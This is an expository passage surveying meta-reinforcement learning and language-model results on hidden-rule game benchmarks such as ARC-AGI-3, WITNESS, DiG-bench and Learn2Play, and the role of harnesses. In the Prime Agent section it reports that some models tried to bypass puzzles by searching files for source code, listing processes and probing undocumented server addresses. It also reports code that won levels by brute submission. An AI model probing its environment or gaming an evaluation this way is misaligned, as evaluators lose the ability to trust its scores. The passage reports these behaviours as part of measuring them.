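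An agent can fail in these worlds because it hasn't discovered the rules or because it can't use them. To separate the two causes, Nikulin and colleagues gave an agent an encoded description of the rules and the goal. They trained it on 65,536 rulesets from the medium benchmark and tested it on 1,024 new ones. It solved the simple rulesets, though not efficiently, but its 20th-percentile score was close to zero, so discovering the rules was not the only obstacle. A low score in XLand-MiniGrid is therefore harder to interpret than one in Liu's text worlds, where the reference model nearly always succeeded once it had the rules.

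The layout may partly explain the difficulty. In *XLand-100B*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment in single-room grids, training an agent for 25 billion steps with the rules visible. They report that the agent did quite well on new rulesets at the first attempt.

### Learning from recordings of other learners

That agent was only the first stage of a larger project. Algorithm distillation is a way of training an agent to learn without giving it any rewards of its own. It works like this:

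1. Train a separate agent by reinforcement learning on each of many tasks, and record everything it does, from its first clumsy episodes to its last.
2. Cut the recordings into stretches that span several episodes.
3. Train a transformer to predict the next action from everything earlier in the stretch.
4. Put the transformer in a new world, carry out the actions it predicts, and add the results to its input.

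The third step minimizes

L(θ) = −Σₜ log π_θ(aₜ | o₁, a₁, r₁, …, oₜ),

where o, a and r are the recorded observations, actions and rewards. This is the usual way of training a network to imitate. The difference lies in the data. Play in the recordings gets better with time, so to predict the next action well, the network has to predict something slightly better than what came before. If it does the same in a new world, it improves there too. Recordings of experts wouldn't have this effect, because experts no longer improve.

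The method needs many tasks. According to Nikulin and colleagues, earlier agents had to see about 2,000 combinations of goals before they began to adapt to new ones, even when the task was just to find two squares on a 9 by 9 grid. The XLand-100B dataset contains recordings from 28,876 medium rulesets, with over 100 billion steps in total, and took 50,000 hours of GPU time to make. A smaller dataset covers 10,000 trivial rulesets.

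Nikulin and colleagues tested the transformers on 1,024 new tasks for 500 episodes each, with modest results. The average return of the transformer trained on the trivial set rose from about 0.28 to 0.4, while the agents in the recordings had reached 0.915 by the end of their training. The transformer trained on the larger set improved faster but ended at a similar level to the first transformer.

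The transformer also did worse as the number of rules grew on rulesets from its own training data, so novelty does not explain the whole problem. The recordings may also contribute. To get any success on hard rulesets, Nikulin and colleagues started every recorded agent on this set from the agent that had trained with the rules visible. Many recordings therefore begin with good play and contain little improvement to imitate.

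Nikulin and colleagues also tried the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which learns to predict the best action from a random sample of experience in the same world. It didn't learn to adapt even on the trivial tasks. They attribute the failure to partial observability, because the method relies on knowing the current state but the agent sees only a few cells of these grids.

### Training on random decision processes

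All XLand-MiniGrid rulesets have the same tree structure, and a transformer that has learned to work through such trees may be useless on other kinds of tasks. *OmniRL* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) therefore drops objects and space, and trains on hundreds of thousands of random decision processes, which are tables of states and rewards much like Miconi's. The conference version, *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds*, calls the generator AnyMDP and claims that its tasks share relatively little structure.

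OmniRL also learns from recorded histories, but these come from many kinds of policy instead of one improving agent. In their conference slides, Wang and colleagues say that plain distillation is ineffective and that RL² is effective but needs more resources. The weak results on XLand-100B fit their view of plain distillation.

When training worlds share less structure, an agent can learn less in advance about the next world and needs more experience there. An agent trained in XLand-MiniGrid can rely on objects staying where it puts them, whereas one trained only on random tables has to learn this again for every state. *ICR-RL* (2025), which presents a rival method, raises two further objections: OmniRL works only with discrete states and actions, and it depends on massive training of a very specific kind. The rival method instead uses a general-purpose model for predicting values in tables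 of data, without any training on reinforcement learning.

### Where the results stand in 2026

Work from 2025 and 2026 has not produced a clear ranking of methods. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey that traces the field up to AdA, finds that the best-known methods can't be compared because their tests and performance measures differ. It also notes that many early tests were too simple to show real adaptation.

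*ARM-FM* (2025) evaluates agents on the first 1,000 medium XLand-MiniGrid rulesets, but it uses language models to construct reward machines, which divide a task into stages and can reward the agent for each one. Scores obtained with this help aren't comparable to those of agents that have to find a hidden goal by themselves.

Very small families of tasks also remain common. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (2026) uses Dark Room, an empty 10 by 10 grid with one goal cell, as one of its tests. Training uses 80 of the 100 possible goals and testing uses the other 20. An agent can use the same procedure for every goal by searching the room and then returning to the cell that gave the reward.

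Robot tasks show a similar pattern. *Meta-World+* (2025) reports modest results for RL² and another standard method when the test tasks differ in kind from the training tasks. Both methods do better when only the details of a task change, such as the position of a target.

### Recognizing a task or learning it

When an agent adapts to a new ruleset, it may be using a general method of learning, or it may have learned in training what kinds of ruleset exist, so that it only has to identify the one it is facing. The ideal agent in the example with the ball and the pyramid does only the latter. It starts with two possible rulesets and can usually tell which one it faces after one or two episodes. With a million equally likely rulesets, it would need only about 20 bits of information to identify the right one.

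The two can overlap. AIXI, the theoretical agent from the discussion of universal intelligence, also only identifies which world it is in, but its list of possible worlds contains every computable one. The important difference between agents is how far their lists extend beyond the worlds they were trained on.

AdA's ability to learn extends some way beyond its training tasks. The test tasks were not in its training set, so it can't have memorized them individually, and it experimented sensibly with objects. But it failed at Spacer Tool. Bauer and colleagues also let AdA watch people solve some of the handwritten tasks. This helped a great deal in some cases, but they concluded that human demonstrations could not overcome the limits set by AdA's training tasks. A general learner should have gained most from demonstrations of unfamiliar tasks.

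*From Memories to Maps* (2025) offers more direct evidence from a transformer that learned to find rewards in mazelike tasks. The transformer often went straight to a reward it had come across only once, and it did much better than two versions of Q-learning that received the same experience of each new task. It did better even from places that were not in that experience. It couldn't have learned what to do there from the new task, so its advantage must have come from training. The paper attributes this advantage to a learned prior, meaning expectations about which actions tend to be good.

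Three experiments could help to tell the two explanations apart:

| Experiment | If the agent recognizes worlds | If the agent has a general method |
|---|---|---|
| Compare worlds from training with new ones of the same kind | Better in the worlds from training | About equal |
| Use a kind of rule that training did not contain, and allow many episodes | Stops improving early | Improves, perhaps slowly |
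| Keep the kind of world but change how likely different versions are | Keeps acting on the old expectations | Adjusts as evidence comes in |

*Context and Diversity Matter* (2025) uses the first design for networks that predict what will happen next in a world. It compares training sets with more and less variety, and for its simpler task, balancing a pole on a cart, it keeps the amount of data fixed. Otherwise, a set with more worlds would usually have more data too. Even if the scores were equal, the agent might only be recognizing the general form "X beside Y makes Z" and filling in the objects.

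The test of new goals in XLand-MiniGrid comes closest to the second, more demanding experiment. The large drop in scores suggests that the agent was recognizing familiar goals rather than learning new ones. But 25 episodes may be too few for a slow learner, and a single total can't show whether the agent was still improving at the end. A better version would plot the score over several hundred episodes and add a control agent whose memory is wiped after each one. If the control did just as well, the agent would be succeeding by luck or habit. The training would also have to include long runs, because AdA stopped improving after 13 episodes when it had trained on at most six, but kept improving for longer when it had trained on up to 24.

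*RL^3* (2023) includes a version of the third experiment. Its agents train on random decision processes with ten states and five actions, where every probability distribution over the next states is equally likely. In the shifted test, each action usually leads to one of only a few states. Such simple worlds also let researchers compare an agent with known standards. *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner* (2017) compares its agent with a textbook method that updates explicit beliefs about the world, and with a planner that knows the whole table and so gives an upper limit on the score. No comparable standard exists for XLand-MiniGrid, where nobody has worked out how fast an ideal learner would find the rules.

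A test can also differ too much from the training worlds. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) tests learning algorithms trained on random grid worlds on very different problems, including controlling a simulated humanoid. The paper leaves these results out of its main comparison because the gap between training and testing is unrealistic and the conclusions would be doubtful. Failure on such different problems is weak evidence of whether the algorithm can learn a new rule on a grid.

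*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) trains a language model over several episodes at a time on games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack, then tests it on moderately different games, such as Mastermind and mazes, which call for different strategies. This test also leaves some doubt about whether the model is learning a new game or recognizing a familiar one, because it has probably read about Mastermind.

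## How language models do in games with hidden rules

A language model needs software, called a harness, to show it the world, store its notes, supply any tools and carry out its actions. Harnesses differ from test to test, and in 2026 changing the harness shifted some models' scores by more than 50 points.

### What the model sees and remembers

In the basic setup for ARC-AGI-3, the model receives a 64 by 64 grid of numbers on each turn, with each number giving a cell's colour. If its last action set off an animation, it receives several grids. It can press one of up to five keys, undo its last action or select a cell, though each game allows only some of these. The ARC Prize Foundation gives it no tools and only five short sentences of instructions, telling it to win the game and that it will get its whole reply back on the next turn. The model can therefore use its reply to keep notes.

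Current models usually reason at length before they reply, in text that the user doesn't see, and the basic setup doesn't keep that text between turns. In the 25-cell world, a model might conclude that the ball does nothing beside the pyramid but write only "pick up" in its reply. On the next turn, it would have no record of the conclusion.

WITNESS, the set of path-drawing puzzles from Ning and colleagues, gives the model more support. The harness draws the board in text characters with a legend, and adds the path so far, the effect of the last action and the outcome of recent attempts. The model is told which actions submit a path and restart the level, but it has to work out the direction of each of the other four. Its instructions include advice on method, such as testing one hypothesis at a time and never adopting a rule after a single observation.

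*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) presents 70 handmade games in which the whole world is a short string of characters, usually on one line, instead of a grid. The player knows neither the rules nor the goal. Many of the games have a creative mode, a sandbox where experiments don't use up the steps allowed for the level. In one game, the player has learned to build a bridge by activating a letter n, but the bridge is too short for the next barrier. The player can discover by experimenting in the sandbox that standing on a ~ makes the bridge three times as long.

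Learn2Play, the set of odd text games from Li and colleagues, lets the model play the same game several times. They run eleven models in OpenCode, a general coding harness, to compare them under the same conditions.

| Test and harness | What the model sees | What it can look back on | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, basic setup | A grid of colour numbers | Its own last reply | None |
| WITNESS | A board in text characters | Up to 15 rules it has written down, and recent attempts | None |
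| DiG-bench, basic harness | A short string | The full history, plus its own reasoning where the provider allows this | None |
| Learn2Play with OpenCode | A description and a list of valid actions | Feedback from earlier episodes | Command line and files |

### From under 1% to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3

No model reached 1% when ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026. On the 55 games set aside for company models, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.10%. These are RHAE scores, which compare the number of actions a model takes with the number people need and give late levels the most weight. In a game with six levels, completing only the first at the human pace earns 1/21, or 4.8%. A model that did this in about one game in ten and completed no levels in the rest would average about 0.5%.

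In September 2026, ARC Prize reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's minimal setup, the Standard harness, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, both records at the time. In the Standard harness, the model has only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness uses two features that OpenAI designed for its models. One preserves the model's hidden reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, compaction, condenses a long conversation so that the model can keep building on its earlier work. Neither feature gives the model any information about the games.

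ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it replies:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, but the gap is still 36 points when both harnesses run at maximum effort. Astra did better with the Provider Adapter and reasoning switched off than with the Standard harness and the most reasoning. Keeping a record of earlier thinking evidently mattered more than thinking harder on each turn. When Astra solved the same game at the same effort with both harnesses, it also used 49% fewer tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) with the Provider Adapter.

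Under the Standard harness, Astra scored higher with no reasoning than with low reasoning effort. This may be because a model with reasoning switched off works through the problem in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize observed that once a strong model has worked out a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. It had expected models to keep needing more actions than people even after they learned to finish the games.

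Astra seems to have kept track of the mechanics in its notes, using a compact notation it made up for each game. One plan read `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`, an ordered list of changes to two coloured mechanisms. In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and for moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened.

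### Eighteen models on WITNESS

The same month, Astra did much worse on WITNESS. Ning and most of his co-authors work at the company Fleet AI. They tested 18 models on 17 private games of 20 levels each. Each model made 85 runs, five per game. A run ended when the model failed to solve a level within 300 actions or had used its 1,000 replies.

| Model | RHAE on the first five levels | Levels solved per run, out of 20 | Complete runs, out of 85 |
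|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 36.4 | 4.87 | 2 |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.6 | 4.76 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro (OpenAI) | 29.8 | 4.69 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 27.6 | 4.58 | 10 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 24.6 | 2.93 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.4 | 1.32 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.0 | 0.52 | 0 |

Fable 5 had the best result, solving 24% of all levels. This figure is lower than its success rate on the levels it tried, because one failure ends the run and the levels after it count as unsolved. Fable 5 averaged about 4.9 levels per run, as would a model with an 83% chance of solving each level it reached.

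The first five levels use small grids and introduce the rules, while the later ones mostly test planning on larger boards. Fable 5 leads on the first five levels, but Astra Pro leads over all 20, with an RHAE of 12.8 against 8.3 for Fable 5. The ranking at the top is not very reliable, because Opus 5 had a limit of 16,000 tokens for its reasoning, while Fable 5 and both versions of Astra ran at their maximum setting.

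Astra's results are more polarized than the averages suggest. The ten runs it completed account for 200 of the 389 levels it solved, and it averaged only 2.5 levels in the other 75. Fable 5 averaged 4.5 levels in the runs it did not complete. This fits the all-or-nothing pattern that ARC Prize saw.

### Finding the rules and using them

Ning and colleagues gave models a rule card, a plain description of the game's true rules, to separate failures to find the rules from failures to use them. In other runs, the same models received a text of the same length with general advice on observing and testing. Both texts explained what each action does, so the comparison isolates the effect of knowing the rules. Each model played the first five levels of each of the eight public validation games, five times per game, with its separate reasoning mode switched off.

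| Model | RHAE with no extra text | With general advice | With the true rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 59.9 | 63.6 | 97.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | 68.8 | 98.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8.0 | 9.1 | 10.1 |

When given the rules, Opus 5 and Astra solved every level in all 40 of their runs. Without any extra text, Opus 5 completed all five levels in 30 runs and Astra in 25. Both models could use the rules, so most of their difficulty was in finding them. General advice accounts for only a small part of the gain.

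Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, scored one point higher with the rules than with general advice, which is well within the variation between its runs. It couldn't use the rules even though it was free to read them. Training seems to partly teach this skill. After reinforcement learning on other WITNESS games, the same model scored 20.2 with general advice and 47.7 with the rules.

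The experiment covers only small boards. Planning on level 15 may well be hard even for a model that knows the rules. Four of the eight games use rules from the published video game, which the models may have read about, so the scores without a card may be higher than they would be on completely new rules.

Battleday and colleagues found an even larger effect of knowing the rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 of the 70 games in DiG-bench without the rules and 69 with them. The rules it was given described how the game works and what counts as winning, but included no strategy. With them, the model almost stopped using the sandbox, as one would expect if it had been using the sandbox to look for the rules.

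Newer models do better on DiG-bench. In the basic harness, Opus 5 won 50 of the 70 games, while the weakest model, Qwen 3.6 27B, won one. Battleday and colleagues sort the games into seven tiers by how hard models find them. At least one model won 57 of the 70 games, but only 9 of the 20 games in the two hardest tiers had a winner. These figures are approximate because most models played each game only once.

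For each game, at least one person won on the first attempt. The players were mostly puzzle enthusiasts, and some played for over an hour without a break, so their success shows that the games are fair, but not that they are easy. Battleday and colleagues do not penalize extra steps within the limit because they want to encourage experiments that don't lead directly to the goal. On levels that both people and Gemini solved, people took 49 steps on average and Gemini took 46.

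### Changing what surrounds the model

Ning and colleagues also changed the harness while keeping the models and the 17 private games the same. The table gives RHAE on the first five levels.

| Setup | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual harness | 30.6 | 22.8 | 24.6 | 6.4 |
| Raw grid instead of the text board | 30.3 | 11.0 | 8.7 | 1.0 |
| Minimal harness with the raw grid | 11.3 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
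| Prime Agent, with code execution | 68.1 | 59.9 | 48.0 | 26.6 |
| Prime Agent, not counting levels won by repeated submission or without the model | 55.3 | 37.2 | 42.2 | 23.5 |
| Prime Agent, counting only levels where the model chose the moves itself | 4.4 | 0.1 | 9.2 | 5.9 |

Replacing the text board with raw numbers hardly affected Opus 5, but it cut the other three models' scores by half or more. A low score on a raw grid can therefore reflect trouble reading the board, and the difference between two models' scores on raw grids may depend as much on how well they read the board as on how well they find rules. For example, Kimi K3 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.8 with the text board but lower with raw numbers.

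The layout may also have lowered the first ARC-AGI-3 scores. Battleday and colleagues translated five of its public games into strings, and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of all five in about as many steps as people took. The same model had scored 0.40% on the private games. This comparison is only suggestive, because the public games are easier and the DiG-bench harness also keeps the model's history and reasoning.

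Prime Agent raised scores the most. It gives the model a Python session where it can process the grid, store programs and send actions to the game. To find out where the improvement came from, Ning and colleagues checked the recorded runs and removed credit for levels that the model had not really played. They excluded a level if the model's code made three or more failed submissions in one go, kept sending actions in the background, or won the level before the model had looked at it.

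Prime Agent added 37.5 points for Opus 5, and these exclusions remove 12.8 of them, about a third. They remove 61% of the gain for Opus 4.8, 25% for Kimi K3 and 15% for Qwen3.8-27B. These shares are probably too high, because excluding a level also removes the credit for all later levels in that run.

Ning and colleagues then excluded every level in which code had produced the winning moves by any kind of search or calculation. The two Opus models' scores fell almost to zero, and all four models scored lower than they had in the usual harness. Most of the levels won with Prime Agent thus depended on programs. However, the stricter count excludes both levels in which a program submitted paths until the game accepted one, so that the model didn't have to discover the rule, and levels in which the model had already worked out the rule and used a program only to plan a path. The rescored results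 also don't show how the models would have done without code, because they might then have played differently.

Some models used the Python session to try to bypass the puzzle. They searched files for the rules or the game's source code, listed running processes and tried undocumented addresses on the game server, but found nothing useful.

On DiG-bench, harnesses with code execution brought no such improvement. Battleday and colleagues tested such harnesses, including Prime Agent with Opus 5, on the 20 hardest games. In three cases they could compare the results with the same model in the basic harness, and none showed a gain. A likely reason is that a program can search the clear set of possible paths on a WITNESS board, whereas in these games the player doesn't know what to search for. With 20 games and mostly single runs, though, they could have missed a moderate effect.

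### Learning over repeated attempts

Most of these scores come from playing a game once. Li and colleagues measure how much an agent improves when it replays a game. The agent plays each of the 15 ordinary games five times and each of the 5 hard ones ten times, with no change to the model's weights.

Their main measure of improvement, Learning Gain, is

LG = (average score in the last k episodes) − (average score in the first k episodes),

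where k is 2 for ordinary games and 3 for hard ones. An agent that scores 20, 40, 60, 60 and 60 has a Learning Gain of 60 − 30 = 30. An agent that scores 80 every time has a gain of 0, although it plays better throughout, so Li and colleagues also report each agent's average and best scores.

Different models lead on different measures. With OpenCode, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had the highest average (61.0) and the highest peak (80.1), but Qwen 3.8 Max had the largest gain, at 25.2 points against 23.0. GPT-6 Astra was second on all four measures that Li and colleagues used. GPT-5 Mini gained only 9.2 points. In one run of a game about choosing dishes for a king, it kept picking dishes by their position on the menu and ignored his reactions. Kimi K3 used his reactions to decide which property of the food to test next.

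Li and colleagues also compared ways of carrying experience from one episode to the next. Some methods have the model condense each episode into lessons or rules, while the simplest method, Memory, gives the model the full record of earlier episodes. With Kimi K3, Memory beat all the methods that condense experience. Li and colleagues explain that a full record lets the model revise a wrong conclusion, while a written rule can remain after the evidence for it is gone. In a game about combining ingredients into gems, one method generated an instruction, after a single failed combination, to avoid many others, including one that would have worked.

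The explanation is plausible, but the result depends on the model. With Opus 5, two of the condensing methods had higher average and peak scores than Memory, possibly because a capable model writes better lessons. The agents needed some record of earlier episodes. Without one, Kimi K3 gained 0.3 points and Opus 5 lost 5.1.

In half of the games, the characters, objects or layout change between episodes while the rules stay the same. Li and colleagues compared how quickly agents learned in these games and in versions where nothing changes, measured by the average number of points gained per episode. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 learned faster than Opus 5 when nothing changed (4.90 points against 4.10) but slower when the details changed (2.23 against 3.51). In an office game, Opus 5 applied what it had learned about one set of bosses to the next, while Sonnet 5 tested each new boss's preferences from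 scratch.

College students played the same games, with 21 to 30 people per game. The peak scores of the best player in each game averaged 84.3, higher than any agent's. But Li and colleagues chose these players for their peak scores, while each agent's result is an average of three trials, so the comparison shows what people can achieve rather than what they usually do. Over all episodes, these players averaged 53.5, less than Opus 5.5.

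In games that stayed the same, the three best human players in each game varied their actions more from one episode to the next than agents did. After a worse episode, these players set a new personal best in the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents. Agents more often stayed with a strategy that partly worked. For example, in one run of the gem game, Opus 5 concluded after several failures that more valuable gems were impossible and went back to its known recipes.

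### Answering before the evidence is in

An agent that stops experimenting too early may not realize what it is missing, or it may know and stop anyway. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with small open models that can process images and have 4 or 8 billion parameters. Before each action, the model had to list the answers it still considered possible.

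In one task, a red cylinder is under one of four cups. The model lifts cup 1, which hides something else, and cup 3, which is empty, so the cylinder must be under cup 2 or cup 4. If the model answers now, it has a 50% chance of being right, but lifting one more cup would show where the cylinder is. The simulator can calculate such probabilities exactly at every step with Bayes' rule. In these tasks each observation is either certain or impossible under a given answer, so the calculation only requires eliminating the answers that the evidence rules out.

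The models often wrote that several answers were possible and then chose one anyway, although their instructions were to wait until the evidence identified the answer. When the evidence was insufficient and their own list still contained several answers, they chose one on 3% to 68% of turns, depending on the model and the tasks. A harness that rejected the first answer did not solve the problem.

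Ordinary reinforcement learning can encourage this habit, because it rewards a lucky guess as much as a justified answer. Sin and colleagues instead trained the models with a reward based on the calculated probabilities. Choosing cup 4 in the example loses about 7 points whether or not the cylinder is there, while lifting another cup loses almost none. After this training, the models answered against their own lists on at most 2.2% of such turns. Their accuracy was on average 17 percentage points higher than that of the untrained models.

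The trained models improved because they waited longer before answering. With the same amount of evidence, their answers were no more accurate than before training, and each step revealed about as much. Knowing when to stop is therefore a separate skill from choosing good experiments or interpreting their results. It is unclear how far this applies to hidden rules or to the largest models. The players in these tasks look for a hidden object or answer, often in a familiar game such as Minesweeper, and nobody has run the same check on a model like Opus 5 or Astra in WITNESS. A similar check in WITNESS would require a list of possible rules with a probability for each.

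### Whether the harness belongs in the measurement

The ARC Prize Foundation wants to measure how well a system handles problems that nobody prepared it for. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it therefore kept specialized harnesses off its official leaderboard and gave them a separate one, whose scores it does not verify. The foundation is concerned that a harness can contain much of its designer's own understanding of the games, for example in its instructions or choice of tools. As an extreme example, it published a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves. It also argues that a general AI system should be able to solve the games on first contact without a briefing or external tools, because people can.

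The foundation's main evidence comes from a harness that a team at Duke University built with three public games in mind, which let the model run code to search its history of actions. The foundation then tried it on the other public games. On a variant of one, it raised the score of Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1%, and on another the score stayed at 0%. Neither game was among the three that the team had worked on, so the harness helped on one unseen game but not on the other. This shows that its benefit is unreliable, which is a weaker claim than the foundation's conclusion that success with such a harness doesn't carry over to unseen games.

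The opposing view is that a test without a harness understates what the system can do, because people use models with one. Battleday and colleagues preserve the models' reasoning between turns even in their basic harness, to give the models the best chance. They cite a July 2026 post in which OpenAI staff credit two settings with tripling the company's scores on ARC-AGI-3. Li and colleagues found that two models scored higher in their own makers' harnesses than in OpenCode. The average peak score of Opus 5 rose from 74.5 to 81.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code, and that of GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 57.0 to 74.3 in OpenAI's Codex. They attribute the gains to a close fit between the models and these harnesses, which the models are trained with.

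Since September, ARC Prize has reported results with both of its own harnesses. It uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models under the same conditions and the Provider Adapter to show what a model can do with its maker's features. It still thinks a future general AI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

This seems a reasonable way to handle Astra's scores. The Provider Adapter supplies memory but no strategy for the games, so the charge of contamination doesn't apply to it. The charge is stronger against a harness built around particular games. Prime Agent is a general tool, but on WITNESS it lets a program search for the answer, which changes what the score measures.

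A neutral harness may not exist. Ning and colleagues use one harness for all their models, but it includes advice on how to form and test hypotheses, and Opus 5's score falls by almost two thirds without the harness's various supports. Leaving out the harness does not isolate the model either, because, as the foundation acknowledges, a company may run its own tools behind its model's public interface. The foundation also expects companies to adopt the best ideas from harnesses behind that interface. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, began as an outside technique before OpenAI built it into o1.

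## What a high score shows about learning outside the test

GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 shows that a system can work out the rules of small, unfamiliar games at least as efficiently as people do. Concluding that the same system can learn any new procedure equally well, such as how to run an unfamiliar laboratory instrument or apply a company's odd accounting rules, requires three further assumptions. These are that the system did its learning during the test and not beforehand, that its way of learning works on other material, and that learning elsewhere takes roughly the same abilities as learning these games.

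Astra's own results are a reason for caution. In the same month, it solved only 23% of the levels in WITNESS, another test with hidden rules on a grid. The two tests used different harnesses, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

### Practice on lookalike tasks

A model can overfit to a whole family of tasks without having seen any of the test tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation describes a simple way to bring this about:

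1. Have a model write new tasks in the style of the test.
2. Have it try to solve them.
3. Check the solutions with a program.
4. Train the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions.
5. Repeat, up to millions of tasks.

After enough rounds, almost any test task resembles one the model has practised, so the model has little left to learn during the test. Chollet's lookup table works the same way on a smaller scale.

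XLand-MiniGrid allows 164,220 rules in which two neighbouring objects turn into a third, different one. A developer who draws a million of these rules at random will include each about six times on average and miss only about 1 in 440. An agent trained on them still has to find out which rule holds in its current world, but unlike an unprepared player, it has already learned to do so by trying pairs of objects.

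Practice can replace even more of the learning in the older, static ARC puzzles, where solved examples show the rule and the solver doesn't need to experiment. NVIDIA's NVARC team won the 2025 ARC Prize competition with 24% on ARC-AGI-2. The team trained a model with only 4 billion parameters on generated practice tasks, then trained it further during the test. The result doesn't show how much the practice tasks contributed.

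The ARC Prize Foundation cites Gemini 3 Deep Think's unprompted use of ARC's standard colours as evidence that leading models have practised, by design or by accident, on puzzles that resemble ARC's. On an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". Even if it had known the ten colours and guessed which number went with each, it would have got both right only 1 time in 90.

This is strong evidence that the model had seen ARC material and recognized the format, but weak evidence that it had practised on millions of generated tasks. The first ARC puzzles have been public since 2019, and a model could have learned the colour code from ordinary web pages about them. It also doesn't show how much familiarity raised the score. A better test would disguise the puzzles, for example by giving each colour a different number, and measure how far the score falls.

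The foundation can keep a specialized harness off its official leaderboard, but it can't inspect a company's training data.

Automatic generators make it harder to protect a test against practice. A developer with a pipeline like WitnessForge can produce practice games as easily as a test designer can produce new private ones, and the two sets will resemble each other. Replacing the private games keeps the answers secret, but practice can still help unless the new games use kinds of rules that the developer did not anticipate.

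### Does training on hidden rules help elsewhere?

If practice on hidden rules taught a general way of learning, it should also help with other tasks. Ning and colleagues tested this by training two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B, on 22 WITNESS games. Training ran for 30 rounds, and in each round the model played every game eight times, up to the tenth level. The reward for one play of a game was

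R = n + 0.5·b − 0.005·c,

where n is the number of levels solved, b is 1 if the model solved all ten and 0 otherwise, and c is the number of replies it used. A model that solved four levels in 60 replies would earn 4 − 0.3 = 3.7. If its eight plays of that game earned 2.2 on average, training would make the replies from this play more likely. The reward doesn't depend on whether the model states the rule correctly.

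The larger model improved on games whose rules it had not trained on. Its RHAE on the first five levels of the private games rose from 2.1 to 5.4, and it solved 122 of 1,700 levels instead of 67. It must therefore have learned something more general than the 22 sets of rules, although it still failed 93% of the levels. Both scores were measured with the model's reasoning mode off. The model scored 6.4 before this training with that mode at its highest setting, so the gain from training is modest by comparison.

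Another comparison suggests that the model mainly learned to use rules rather than to find them. On the public validation games, training raised its score by almost 38 points when it was given the rules, but by only 7.9 points, from 8.0 to 15.9, when it had to find them. The model also showed signs of getting better at finding rules, since it learned to discard more of those it had proposed earlier.

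The 9B model didn't improve on its training games, so it had no learning to transfer to the validation games, where it didn't improve either. Ning and colleagues explain that it got no useful learning signal, as expected if it rarely succeeded.

Ning and colleagues then gave the 27B model four outside tests, this time with its reasoning mode on. The table shows the results after 20 rounds of training.

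| Test | What it measures | Before | After | Does the 95% interval for the gain exclude zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CipherBank | Newly invented ciphers solved | 73.8% | 78.6% | Yes |
| PhysGym | Physical laws found by experiment | 44.7% | 48.1% | No, it starts at zero |
| WILT | Wrong hypotheses ruled out in five experiments | 86.3% | 88.6% | Yes |
| Failing-to-Falsify | Experiments that go against the model's own hypothesis | 49.3% | 55.4% | No |

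The last test uses a classic puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. The player learns that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule and tries other triples to find the rule. Someone who suspects "each number is two more than the last" and tries 8, 10, 12 learns little from a yes, because many other rules also allow it. Trying 1, 2, 3 is more useful, since a yes would show that the suspected rule is too narrow.

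The average gain over the four tests was 4.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.1 to 6.2. After only ten rounds, it was 1.6 points, and the interval included zero. The largest of the four gains is one of the least certain and measures a habit rather than success. Without it, the average gain is 3.5 points. The confidence interval comes from resampling the test results, so it doesn't cover differences between training runs. These can matter, since two runs of a related training method diverged early on.

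I think the transfer is probably real, but small and narrow. In all four tests, the model has to find or test a hidden rule, law or cipher, so the experiment provides little evidence about learning a procedure from a manual or a colleague.

### Games compared with mathematics and code

Training on almost anything with checkable answers might improve a model's reasoning, so the gain from games should be compared with the gain from other training. Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) make this comparison in *GLYPHBENCH*. They built more than 360 game tasks in which the model sees a grid of text symbols with a legend. Using the same method, they trained one copy of Qwen3.5-4B on 100 of these tasks, another on 100 mathematics problems and a third on 100 programming problems. They then gave all the models 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles,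 with three attempts at each.

| Training | Correct answers on Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 56.0% |
| Programming | 59.0% |
| Mathematics | 62.3% |
| Games | 63.5% |

Games scored 1.2 points higher than mathematics, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 2.0. Games did better in algebra, graph problems, ARC-style puzzles and games, while mathematics did better in geometry and a group of tasks labelled cognition.

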